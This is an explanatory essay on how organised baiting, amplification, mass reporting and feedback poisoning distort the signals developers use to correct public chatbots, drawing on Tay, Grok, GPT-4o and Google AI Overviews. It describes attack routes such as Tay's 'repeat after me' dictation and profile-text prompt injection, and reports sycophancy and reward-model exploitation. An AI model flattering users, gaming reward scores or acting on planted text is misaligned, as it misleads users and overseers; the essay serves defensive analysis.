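# Organized baiting and mass reaction as false feedback for chatbots that post in public

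## Public chatbots and the feedback that corrects them

A platform chatbot posts its answers publicly on a social platform. The best-known example is Grok, which xAI runs on X, formerly Twitter. Anyone can ask it a question in public, copy or share the answer, or complain about it. The developer finds and fixes faults using feedback signals, meaning anything that helps it learn whether an output was good or bad, such as complaints, ratings, replies and press coverage. People who dislike a chatbot, or who want it to take their side, can organize to provoke bad outputs, spread them and complain in large numbers. A developer who trusts this feedback without checking it may correct something that was never wrong, or miss a real fault among the organized complaints.

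Most assistants on social platforms still answer in private, as Meta AI does on Instagram. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studies an exception, X, where users have been able to summon Grok into any thread since 7 March 2025 by typing @grok in a post. Nearly four-fifths of the requests in the paper's sample were replies in existing conversations, with questions such as "Is this true?" or "Who is right?"

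The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. When a user tags the chatbot, software combines the user's post, some of the thread above it, the developer's standing instructions and sometimes live search results into one long text for the model. The model generates a continuation, and the software posts it in the thread under the chatbot's name. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI gave Grok data from X both during training and when answering. The same request can produce different wording on different tries, which helps anyone trying to get a particular answer.

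### Ways of changing what a chatbot posts

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. A developer can train the model again with some text removed or added, but this takes time and money, and the effects are hard to confine to one subject.

Preference training starts with a model that can already write. People rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces more answers like those rated highly and fewer like those rated badly. The adjustment also affects answers that nobody rated. If raters keep marking down blunt answers about medicine, the model may become vaguer about law and money too. This generalization makes the method useful, but it also gives people a reason to submit dishonest ratings.

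The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, such as not to insult other users. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt from time to time. A developer can edit the prompt in minutes, and the change applies to the next reply. However, the edit does not change the model's weights, so a request that encourages the unwanted answer strongly enough may still produce it.

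An output filter checks the finished text and can block or replace it before anyone sees it. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words, which blocks slurs but also blocks a history lesson that quotes one. More elaborate filters use a second model to evaluate the text.

The last form of correction is suspension, in which the developer switches off a feature or the whole account. Mei and colleagues note that public backlash has driven xAI to do this temporarily, and they cite the outcry over Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as one example. Suspension stops the harm immediately but does not show what caused it.

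### From baiting to feedback poisoning

Baiting means prompting a chatbot for a bad output to show to others. Suppose a platform has a chatbot called Wren, and members of a motorists' forum on the platform think Wren favours cyclists. One member asks Wren to answer as an enraged cyclist, and on the eleventh attempt gets a sentence wishing all drivers dead.

The member crops the request out of the picture and posts the rest. Accounts with large followings repost it, and a million people see a sentence that perhaps twenty would have seen in the thread. Amplification means spreading an output to far more people than see the chatbot's usual replies. The gap can be very wide for a platform chatbot, since half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues checked after two days had 20 views or fewer.

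Next the forum pins a link to the platform's complaint form, with wording to paste, and four thousand complaints arrive overnight. This is called mass reporting, where many accounts agree to file complaints about the same target. Members also go together into threads where strangers are asking Wren about parking and road works, vote down its replies and heckle beneath them. This is called brigading, where members of one community go elsewhere together to vote, comment or report.

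A few go further. They know that Wren's developer uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in preference training, so they spend a week rating accurate answers about cyclists' right of way as bad and answers that blame cyclists as good. This is feedback poisoning, which means submitting ratings or conversations meant to change what a model learns when the developer trains on them. Researchers have done this successfully in experiments.

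The sentence about dead drivers is a manufactured failure, meaning one that exists because people set out to produce it. A forged screenshot of Wren would count as one too. The sentence may also expose a genuine failure, a fault the developer should fix no matter who exposed it, since perhaps Wren ought not to wish people dead in any character. But the forum wants the developer to change what Wren says about cycling law. The episode gives no evidence that Wren misstates that law, so softening its answers on right of way to quiet the complaints would be correcting the wrong thing.

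People also bait private chatbots and post the results, but baiting is easier and more rewarding in a public thread, partly because the audience is already there. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) point out in *@GrokSet* that users of a social platform manage a visible identity in front of others. Likes and replies show them how well they are doing. Some of the people Mei and colleagues observed were clearly performing. One had Grok explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to the people in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. In a private chat, that user would have received the same answer but had no audience. A public thread also shows other users both the prompt and the answer, so they can simply paste the prompt to repeat the trick.

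The thread is also part of the text that the model continues, so a hostile thread can make the reply more hostile. Migliarini and colleagues manually reviewed 366 Grok replies that an automatic classifier had flagged as toxic, and found that the toxicity was seldom unprompted. It was concentrated in replies where users had asked Grok to play a character or where Grok matched a user's own profanity. X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. In one case, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence after deadly rains in Nepal, adding curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok did so, and without the request its reply reads as mockery of the dead.

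A complaint made in a private chat goes only to the developer. On X, a complaint is usually another post, which others can like, copy and add to, so a count of public complaints partly measures how far earlier ones spread. Mei and colleagues classed 7.9% of the interactions they studied as criticism of Grok's behaviour, and most of those were also arguments with it.

### Microsoft's Tay

The first well-known case came nine years before Grok joined threads on X. On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage American girl, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It was a conversational experiment aimed at people aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch the next day: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Microsoft had some grounds for confidence. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, by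 the company's own figure. Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft Research, later wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before releasing it to the public.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the events on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). By his timings, a thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum whose users like to provoke people. For almost six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, and got some laughs. At about 16:50 one Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would post whatever followed the command "repeat after me". About five minutes later, at 16:55, someone posted instructions on the board, with an example to prove that they worked.

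Tay signed off just past midnight, about 16 hours after its launch. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly a hundred a minute. A reporter searched through that many for The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Some of the tweets praised Hitler, and Microsoft spent the morning of the 24th deleting the worst.

Microsoft's explanation changed over several days. An early statement attributed the problem to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." On Thursday a spokesperson's email, reproduced in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, described a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He called the gap a critical oversight and accepted full responsibility for Microsoft,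 but neither he nor the company ever disclosed what the vulnerability was. On 30 March Tay came back online by accident during testing. A second Fortune (2016) report described how it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private.

The launch, the volume, the withdrawal and the sharing of a recipe on 4chan are on record, but explanations of what went wrong inside Tay are mostly inference. Davi Ottenheimer, a blogger who traced many of the offensive tweets back through their threads, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that users had dictated sentences to Tay word for word and had not taught it anything. He said they then took a screenshot of only the last step, which hid the dictation and made it seem that the bot had come up with the words itself. He wrote that dictation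 was almost always the cause in the tens of thousands of tweets he looked at. The sample he published was small and, by his own description, not random.

Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. The Verge agreed that many of the nastiest were copies, but found others that no one had asked Tay to repeat. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cult" and posted "i love feminism now". Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review received an obscene remark about Taylor Swift after doing little more than doubt Tay's abilities. These few examples don't show how often Tay offended without dictation.

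It is harder to settle whether Tay learned its offensive language from the people goading it. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database says that Tay absorbed some of their language and repeated it unprompted, but it cites the Gervais reply, which is weak evidence. Thomas, writing on Exploring Possibility Space, thought the reply was an ordinary mistake by a system that strings together associations from a large body of text, in this case Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. He had first written that the dictated phrases entered Tay's vocabulary, but he withdrew the claim in an update after searching for later uses and finding none. His search is some evidence against the claim, but Microsoft had been deleting tweets, so he could have missed later uses. Thomas also guessed that "repeat after me" was a developer's rule that ordinary quality checks should have caught, though he had no access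 to the code and admitted that he might be wrong.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have foreseen the attack on Tay. They class Tay as learning software, "any software that changes its program in response to its interactions". The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, and developers can usually trace an error to a piece of it. Developers of learning software cannot be sure how it will behave next week, so they should expect abuse they have not thought of and prepare for it. Miller and colleagues say people should have monitored Tay for at least the first 24 hours and held back offensive tweets. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way of knowing whether they had succeeded.

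The general argument depends on Tay having learned, which is the least certain part of the account, since a leftover "repeat after me" rule would have needed no learning. The point about monitoring holds either way, although at a hundred tweets a minute it would have required many moderators or a much slower bot. Miller and colleagues also could not tell whether Microsoft withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the outcry about them. Of these doubts, this one matters most for a developer who relies on public reaction.

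A member of Tay's team looking at one of those screenshots on the evening of 23 March could not have told from it what had caused the bad output. If a user had dictated the sentence, the team needed to delete a function. If Tay had picked it up from earlier conversations, the team had to stop it learning from strangers and discard what it had learned. If the association came from the original training text, 4chan had little to do with it, and polite users would have run into the same fault sooner or later. The screenshot would look the same in all three cases, however widely it spread.

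## Tracing how public reaction reaches the model

Public reaction to a screenshot of a bad answer can change the chatbot even when the screenshot does not show what caused the answer. Some changes happen without a decision by the developer, because the software reads public posts while it answers or trains on ratings as they come in. To stop organized users from steering corrections, a developer has to know every route by which public reaction reaches the model.

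### Five routes

| Route | Who can write to it | How fast it acts | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the chatbot reads while answering (threads, profiles, search results) | Anyone who can post, edit a profile or publish a web page | In the next reply | As long as the software can find the text | Delete the text, or stop the software reading that source |
| Ratings used in preference training | Anyone with a rating button | When the developer releases the next trained version | Until the developer replaces the weights, or longer if later versions train on the same ratings | Restore an earlier model, or retrain without the ratings |
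| Public posts collected as training data | Anyone whose public posts the developer collects | When a version trained on the posts comes out, often months later | As long as the developer builds on those weights or that data | Remove the posts and retrain |
| Reports that feed moderation queues and filters | Anyone with a complaint form | At once if the response is automatic, otherwise when a reviewer reaches the report | Until someone reverses the decision or changes the filter | Restore the post, or delete the filter rule |
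| Complaints and press coverage that lead staff to edit the system prompt | Anyone, though journalists and large accounts get attention most easily | Within minutes of a decision by staff | Until the next edit | Restore the earlier prompt |

Of these routes, the text a chatbot reads while answering is the easiest for the public to influence, since anyone can add to it by replying in the thread. X tells users that Grok can also search public posts and the web before it answers, so a stranger's post can shape a reply in a thread the stranger has never seen. In July 2025, the search results included posts about Grok itself. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, xAI said that Grok has no surname, so it searched for one when users asked and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The spread of one bad answer had helped produce more. Users can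 also influence Grok's replies through their profiles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok repeated inflammatory text from users' profiles that August.

xAI invites users to rate Grok's responses and give a reason, and X says it may train on any conversation a user rates, even if the user has opted out of training. These ratings don't affect the chatbot until the developer trains and releases another version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions in 15 months of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used.

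OpenAI's account also shows that undoing a change to the weights takes longer than editing a prompt. After a bad update in April 2025, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. They had a good earlier version to restore, but a developer that finds dishonest ratings in the data behind every saved version has to train again.

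X may share public posts with xAI for training, along with profile bios, display names and engagement data, so the reposts that amplify a bad answer can also become training data. Users can opt out or make their accounts private, but people who want to influence the model have no reason to do either, and each ordinary user who opts out slightly increases the campaigners' share of the data. X removes deleted Grok conversations from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons, but this does not reverse any training already done on them.

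Reports to moderators can affect a single post, an account or a whole subject. At Meta, reports about a character can send it to a human reviewer, while automatic classifiers reject unsafe prompts and answers during the chat. Mass reporting can fill the reviewers' queue and delay the review of genuine complaints. If the developer also writes new filter rules from reported posts, the people who report them partly choose what the filter blocks.

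Complaints and press coverage change the system prompt only if staff read them, believe them and act. Automatic training on ratings lacks this human check, although the staff may be working late and under public pressure. Changes to the prompt are also easier to inspect when it is public, as Grok's is on GitHub.

Public reaction to one episode can reach the model by several routes, so the developer may correct for it twice. Suppose the motorists' complaints lead staff to tell Wren, in its system prompt, to be more cautious about cycling law. Six weeks later, staff release a new version trained partly on thumbs-down ratings that members of the same forum gave in the week of the complaints. Staff might later decide that the prompt edit was a mistake and remove it, but Wren would remain evasive because of the ratings, and nobody would have a reason to connect its evasiveness to them.

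### A formula for the number of reports

A developer usually notices a problem when the number of reports rises. Several things can cause a rise, and a simple formula separates them. For one kind of prompt, over one period:

*R = N × p × v × r + F*

- *R* is the expected number of reports.
- *N* is the number of prompts of that kind that the chatbot answers.
- *p* is the failure rate, the share of those answers that show the fault.
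- *v* is the average number of views per failed answer, including views of copies and screenshots.
- *r* is the number of reports per view.
- *F* is the number of false reports, which complain of a fault the answer did not have, or of an answer the chatbot never gave.

Baiting raises *N* and *p*, because people send more prompts and choose ones likely to fail. Amplification raises *v*. Mass reporting raises *r* when group members report a real failure they would otherwise have scrolled past, and raises *F* when they report answers that were fine. The developer mostly wants to know *p* in ordinary use, or how common the fault is there. Since four of the terms multiply, a jump in *R* does not show which of them changed.

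The formula is applied to each kind of prompt separately because how prompts are grouped affects the result. If Wren's developer groups all prompts about cycling together, a week of requests to play an enraged cyclist raises the failure rate for the whole subject. If role-play is a separate kind, the developer can see that the failure rate for plain questions about right of way has not changed.

*N* is one of the easier terms to measure, because the developer can count it in its own logs. It can be very large. Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts prompting Grok in the last week of August 2025. Grok answered about 62% of such posts over a three-month period, and at that rate it would have posted more than four million replies that week. At this volume even a very rare fault appears every day, so anyone searching for an example will probably find one.

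Views are harder to measure, since a platform can count them on its own posts but not on a screenshot in someone else's group chat. Average views are also a poor guide to how many people see a typical failure, because half of Grok's replies reach almost nobody while a few spread widely. Most bad answers therefore go unreported for lack of an audience, and the ones people do report are largely the few that spread. The remaining terms, *r* and *F*, depend on what viewers choose to do. Viewers may also influence one another, because someone who sees that others have complained about a post may be readier to complain too. The developer can't infer *p* from *R* without examining a sample of answers that the public did not choose.

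### Corrupted reward channels

The same difficulty appears inside training, where a program adjusts the model and no person looks at each rating. Reinforcement learning gives a program a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts the program to get more of it. Preference training often uses a score derived from people's ratings as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the reward a program receives differs from the one the designer intended. In one of its examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

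They describe the problem with two rewards. In each situation *s*, the true reward *t(s)*, between 0 and 1, measures what the designer wants. The program receives only an observed reward *o(s)*, which a corruption function *C* produces from the true one, so that *o(s) = C(s, t(s))*. When the channel works, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In the lagoon, it turned a low reward into a high one. Random noise tends to average out with more data, but corruption pushes the reward in a consistent direction, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

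If the corruption could take any form, no program can reliably learn the true reward from the observed one. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every situation is 1 − *t(s)* and the corruption flips that number back to *t(s)* before applying *C*. The program observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. But whatever earns it *t* in one world earns it 1 − *t* in the other, so its two totals of true reward over *n* steps always add up to *n*, and the better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure regret, the true reward a program loses compared with the best program for that world. They show that every program's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible program.

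Wren's answers about right of way could be getting thumbs-down ratings because a forum is marking down accurate answers, or because the answers are bad and honest readers dislike them. The developer receives the same ratings in both cases, and another ten thousand would not help the developer tell which explanation is correct.

This result allows for any kind of corruption, which is extreme. Everitt and colleagues also tried a milder case, in which only a few situations are corrupt and good outcomes are plentiful. Even then, a program built to pursue the true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence of it, can do almost as badly as possible. In the cases they constructed, its average loss per step is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of situations open to corruption and 1 is the maximum loss. The program tries everything and then settles on the situation that seems best, but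 its data cannot rule out that this situation is corrupt. These worst cases do not predict how any particular chatbot will fare, but they show that suspecting the ratings is not enough if the developer has no information about which ones are wrong.

One problem is that the program learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so if something there inflates the reward, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied "decoupled" learning, in which the program can get evidence about one situation from another. They prove that it can then recover the true reward if every situation can be observed either by a source known to be uncorrupted or by more than 2*q* sources, when at most *q* of all the sources are corrupt. With 2*q* + 1 observers, for example, at most *q* are wrong and at least *q* + 1 give the correct answer, so a majority vote finds it.

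A developer can approximate the trusted source by drawing a random sample of answers and paying reviewers whom the public cannot reach or impersonate. The majority vote is harder to reproduce. On a social platform the developer does not know *q*, because one group can run many sock puppets, accounts that pretend to be independent people. The proof also depends on all uncorrupted observers agreeing, and honest people often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators separately compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, and trained models to predict which answer people would prefer. A single annotator's verdicts were too noisy to show much of what the models had learned. When the predictions were tested against one annotator picked at random, training raised accuracy in one version of the experiment from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from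 66.8% to as much as 71.0%.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to training methods that collect approval separately from the behaviour being judged. They show that, for a natural class of corruptions, such methods give the program no incentive to interfere with its own feedback. The result does not transfer directly to a forum like the motorists', where the interference comes from outsiders, but it does support the general approach of asking reviewers about answers the developer has selected, as well as those users chose to rate.

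### Ratings that mislead without a plot

A rating system can push a model the wrong way even when nobody attacks it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

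OpenAI's assessment, which it called early, did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to flattery, but weaker evidence of how much they did here.

Before release, the model generally did well in automated evaluations, but none of those required for release tracked flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of some users given the new version with that of users on the old one. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the reason. OpenAI chose to follow the positive results from users over the testers' doubts and launched the model. A week after the release, it called this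 decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and users' choices between two answers. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings therefore has an advantage on these tests. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, OpenAI was largely checking a feedback channel against itself. The testers, who did notice something, were outside that channel.

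Nie and colleagues at Meta trained small models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. Their predictions of continued conversation and of a thumbs-up matched trained annotators' judgements fairly well. But they decided that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and listed four biases.

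Even when people use the rating buttons honestly, their ratings distort the predictor in four ways. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the full answer that follows, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and this teaches flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings varies greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well from the type of conversation alone. Finally, the predictor gives too much weight to how pleased the user seemed in earlier turns.

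Meta kept two of the predictors in a smaller role, the one for whether a user will continue the conversation and the one for whether they will give a thumbs-up. Its system generates several candidate answers to a prompt, scores them and trains the model on the best one if the score is high enough. The main score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, and the two predictors add to the ranking. They can help choose among answers the model already produces, but the model is not trained to seek out answers that maximize them. Meta also caps any one character at 3% of the conversations it selects for training. It did this for balance, but a similar limit would also restrict how much a group could contribute through a single character.

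A scoring model fitted to user traffic preferred the answers of Meta's twelfth version to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the corresponding figure was only 43.7%. When real users tried the twelfth version, measured engagement fell by 2.9%, and the share of replies with emojis had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the scoring model. They now treat a large gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score, as a warning, and aim to keep such win rates below 65%. The internal score was a useful check because it came from different conversations. However, Meta's aim was engagement, so a version that passed these checks could still be wrong about the facts.

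ChatGPT and Meta's characters talk to people in private, so a chatbot that posts on a platform may have other biases as well. Still, the biases found in private chats indicate what a developer should measure before it suspects a campaign. If Wren's overall share of thumbs-down ratings rises, the cause may be that more people are using it for a task that always gets more of them, or that its answers have become shorter. Ratings are evidence of an organized effect only if they differ from the usual ratings for the same kind of prompt.

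### Complaints that pull in opposite directions

Written complaints give reasons, which ratings often lack, but the reasons can conflict. For the Gizmodo article *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) used a freedom-of-information request to obtain consumer complaints about Grok from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153.

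Many complaints were about money, such as difficulty cancelling a subscription or new limits on what subscribers could generate. Others wanted Grok to refuse less. A writer in New Jersey objected that it would not write a fictional kidnapping and lectured on morality instead. Someone in Texas wanted "everything completely uncensored", including explicit deepfakes. In contrast, other users complained of racial bias, and one alleged that Grok had produced disturbing images without being asked, including one of a child being harmed.

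A developer could not tell from the number of complaints in this file whether to loosen or tighten its filters. Loosening them might satisfy the writer but make the last complaint more common, and tightening them would do the reverse. A better filter might meet both demands by allowing the kidnapping scene and still blocking the images. To find out, the developer has to read the complaints and test the outputs behind them.

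Gizmodo could not verify the individual complaints because the commission had redacted them for privacy, and the 153 may not be typical of the 873. Many concern Grok's paid app rather than its public replies on X. Novak reports no sign that the complaints were organized, though at least one person who complained had seen others do the same. A subscriber in Minnesota found that Grok was blocking nearly every video request, and retried prompts that had worked before to make sure. The subscriber then looked at Grok's forum on Reddit and found it full of people angry about the same thing. If the filter had changed, as those users believed, the change produced a sudden crowd of similar complaints without anyone organizing them.

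## Checking what the model said and what caused it

Gizmodo could not verify the Grok complaints it obtained, but a developer can check much more because it runs the software that produced the answers. When a screenshot of a bad answer spreads, staff can look for the original answer, reconstruct the model's input and run the model on it again under different conditions. They need to do this before correcting anything because, as with Tay, the answer in a screenshot can have several possible causes.

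### Replaying a viral answer

Staff first search the server logs, the developer's record of requests and answers, for the wording, account and time in the screenshot. A match confirms that the chatbot gave the answer and shows what the screenshot left out. For the sentence about dead drivers, Wren's logs would show the request to play an enraged cyclist and the ten earlier attempts that produced nothing worth sharing. If there is no match, someone has probably forged the screenshot, though staff should also rule out a gap in the logs or a wrong date.

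Staff then recover everything the model read: the request, the thread, the user's profile, any search results and the system prompt. All of these can change within hours, so staff need the versions the model saw. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, an update to the system prompt in February 2025 briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Anyone who replayed those questions with the corrected prompt would have found nothing wrong. Staff also need the original search results because a new search may return posts about the viral answer itself.

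The logs also need to record which model answered. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI tested Grok 4.1 on users for two weeks before announcing it. During a test like that, two people can ask the same question on the same day and get answers from different models.

After rebuilding the context, staff run it through the same model many times in private and count the failures. One replay shows little because the wording varies between runs. Staff should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and whoever marks the answers should not know which conditions produced them. Staff leave the original answer out of the count because people singled it out for being bad.

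Failure to reproduce a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the answer was forged, because some real faults do not reappear. In August 2026, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of nonsense in reply to ordinary requests, including one for a PDF file. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relays TechCrunch's report that its journalists could not reproduce the problem, which seemed to affect only a small group. Refreshing the session often fixed it. The cause might have been in the hardware or software running the model, in which case replaying the text elsewhere would not have reproduced the fault.

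If the failure reappears, staff remove one element of the context at a time and replay the rest, a method engineers call ablation. According to a July 2025 statement from the Grok account, quoted in Willison (2025), "multiple ablations and experiments" traced that month's offensive posts to three lines of the system prompt. The quoted passage gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

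Removing elements one at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If the same inflammatory sentence is in both the user's profile and the thread, deleting only one copy changes nothing, and staff may wrongly clear both. They can guard against this by also starting from an empty context and adding one element at a time.

Finally, staff ask the model about the same subject in neutral words, from a blank account and outside any thread. They should word the question in many ways, because asking one version 200 times only shows how the model responds to that version.

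### Five classes of viral output

The results let staff sort the output by its cause.

| Class | What the checks find | Where a fault may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated record | The chatbot never gave the answer | Nowhere in the chatbot |
| Words dictated by the user | The answer repeats words that the request supplied | The chatbot's readiness to post strangers' words under its own name |
| Output caused by planted context | The failure mostly disappears when staff remove text that someone placed where the model would read it | The handling of profiles, threads and web pages |
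| Output given on a plain request | The model fails when someone openly asks for something, without dictating the words or planting text | The model's answer, or its failure to refuse |
| Output nobody asked for | The bad content has nothing to do with the request | The system prompt, the training or the software around the model |

A nasty request can still be plain. The member who asked Wren to play an enraged cyclist hid nothing and let Wren choose the words, so the sentence about dead drivers counts as a response to a plain request.

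Users are hardest to blame for output they didn't ask for. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

### A worked example

Suppose another screenshot shows Wren calling all drivers murderers, and the logs show that Wren did give this answer. The request was "Wren, be honest about drivers for once". Wren's software also passes the user's profile to the model, and this user's profile contains a line about murderous drivers. Staff run three sets of 200 replays. In the neutral set, they use a blank account to ask who is usually at fault when a car hits a bicycle.

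| What the model reads | Failures in 200 replays | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full original context | 120 | 60% | About 53% to 67% |
| The same context without the profile text | 2 | 1% | About 0.1% to 3.6% |
| The neutral question alone | 0 | 0% | Up to about 1.5% |

The 120 failures show that the viral answer was not a rare result, because Wren gives it more than half the time in this context. They don't show what Wren tells anyone else.

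Removing the profile text cuts the failure rate from 60% to 1%, too large a drop to be chance, so the profile text caused nearly all the failures in this context. It may not have been sufficient by itself, because the loaded request was also present. To find out, staff would put the profile text back and ask the neutral question. If Wren still failed often, profile text could spoil the answer to a sincere question, which would be a more serious fault.

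Staff should read the two remaining failures, since they happened without the planted text. They could come from a rarer fault that the loaded request triggers.

A model can pass 200 replays without a failure and still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 200 clean replays is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean replays, so staff would need about 3,000 of them to lower it to one in a thousand.

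The figures also don't show that, without the profile text, the neutral question is safer than the loaded one. If both questions had the same failure rate and were replayed 200 times each, two failures in the 400 replays would both come from the same question about half the time.

Staff can therefore attribute the answer to planted context and examine how Wren handles profile text. They have no reason yet to change what it says about drivers or cycling law.

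### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above search results. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of absurd and dangerous answers. Unlike a Grok reply on X, an overview appears only to the person searching, so others had no public post to check the screenshot against.

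Google vice president Liz Reid gave the company's explanation in a 30 May blog post, *AI Overviews*. She wrote that many widely shared screenshots were fakes, including ones that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, and that those overviews "never appeared". Quartz nevertheless counted an answer suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge among the viral cases. Google did not say how it had established that the overviews never appeared, and outsiders cannot search its logs.

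Reid encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. If the same answer comes up, the screenshot is probably real, but a different answer may only mean that the wording varied or that Google had already fixed the fault. Reporters confirmed some of the errors this way. In *Google Search Is Now a Giant Hallucination*, Gizmodo reported receiving overviews that mentioned pizza topped with glue and suggested that Barack Obama was Muslim.

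Google also described searches that seemed designed to produce errors. One real example was "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had searched for before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the overview linked to the article and treated it as an answer. Removing that page from the context would presumably have prevented the error, but nobody appears to have planted it to fool Google, so the case fits the plain-request class better than planted context. Staff can use a removal test to learn which text mattered, but they have to find out separately who put it there and why.

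The contrived search exposed a real failure, because a system that takes satire literally on one subject can do so on others. The advice to put glue on pizza came from joking or trolling forum posts, and someone might sincerely ask how to keep the cheese on. Google also said the system had misread the language on web pages in a small number of cases.

Google made more than a dozen changes aimed at patterns rather than single searches. It improved the detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and relied less on users' posts where they could give misleading advice. It also restricted overviews for kinds of searches where they had not helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. These changes match the causes Google described, but it published no error rates from before and after them. Google reported content policy violations, meaning harmful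 or obscene content, on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with overviews. That figure excludes answers that were merely wrong.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk, November 2025

In November 2025, X users noticed that Grok ranked Elon Musk, xAI's owner, above almost anyone. Engadget lists replies that described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

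The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* described adversarial prompting as goading a system into saying something its makers did not build it to say. It objected that many of the prompts did not fit that description because they were open-ended. Engadget noted that Musk had not explained what was adversarial about seemingly straightforward questions.

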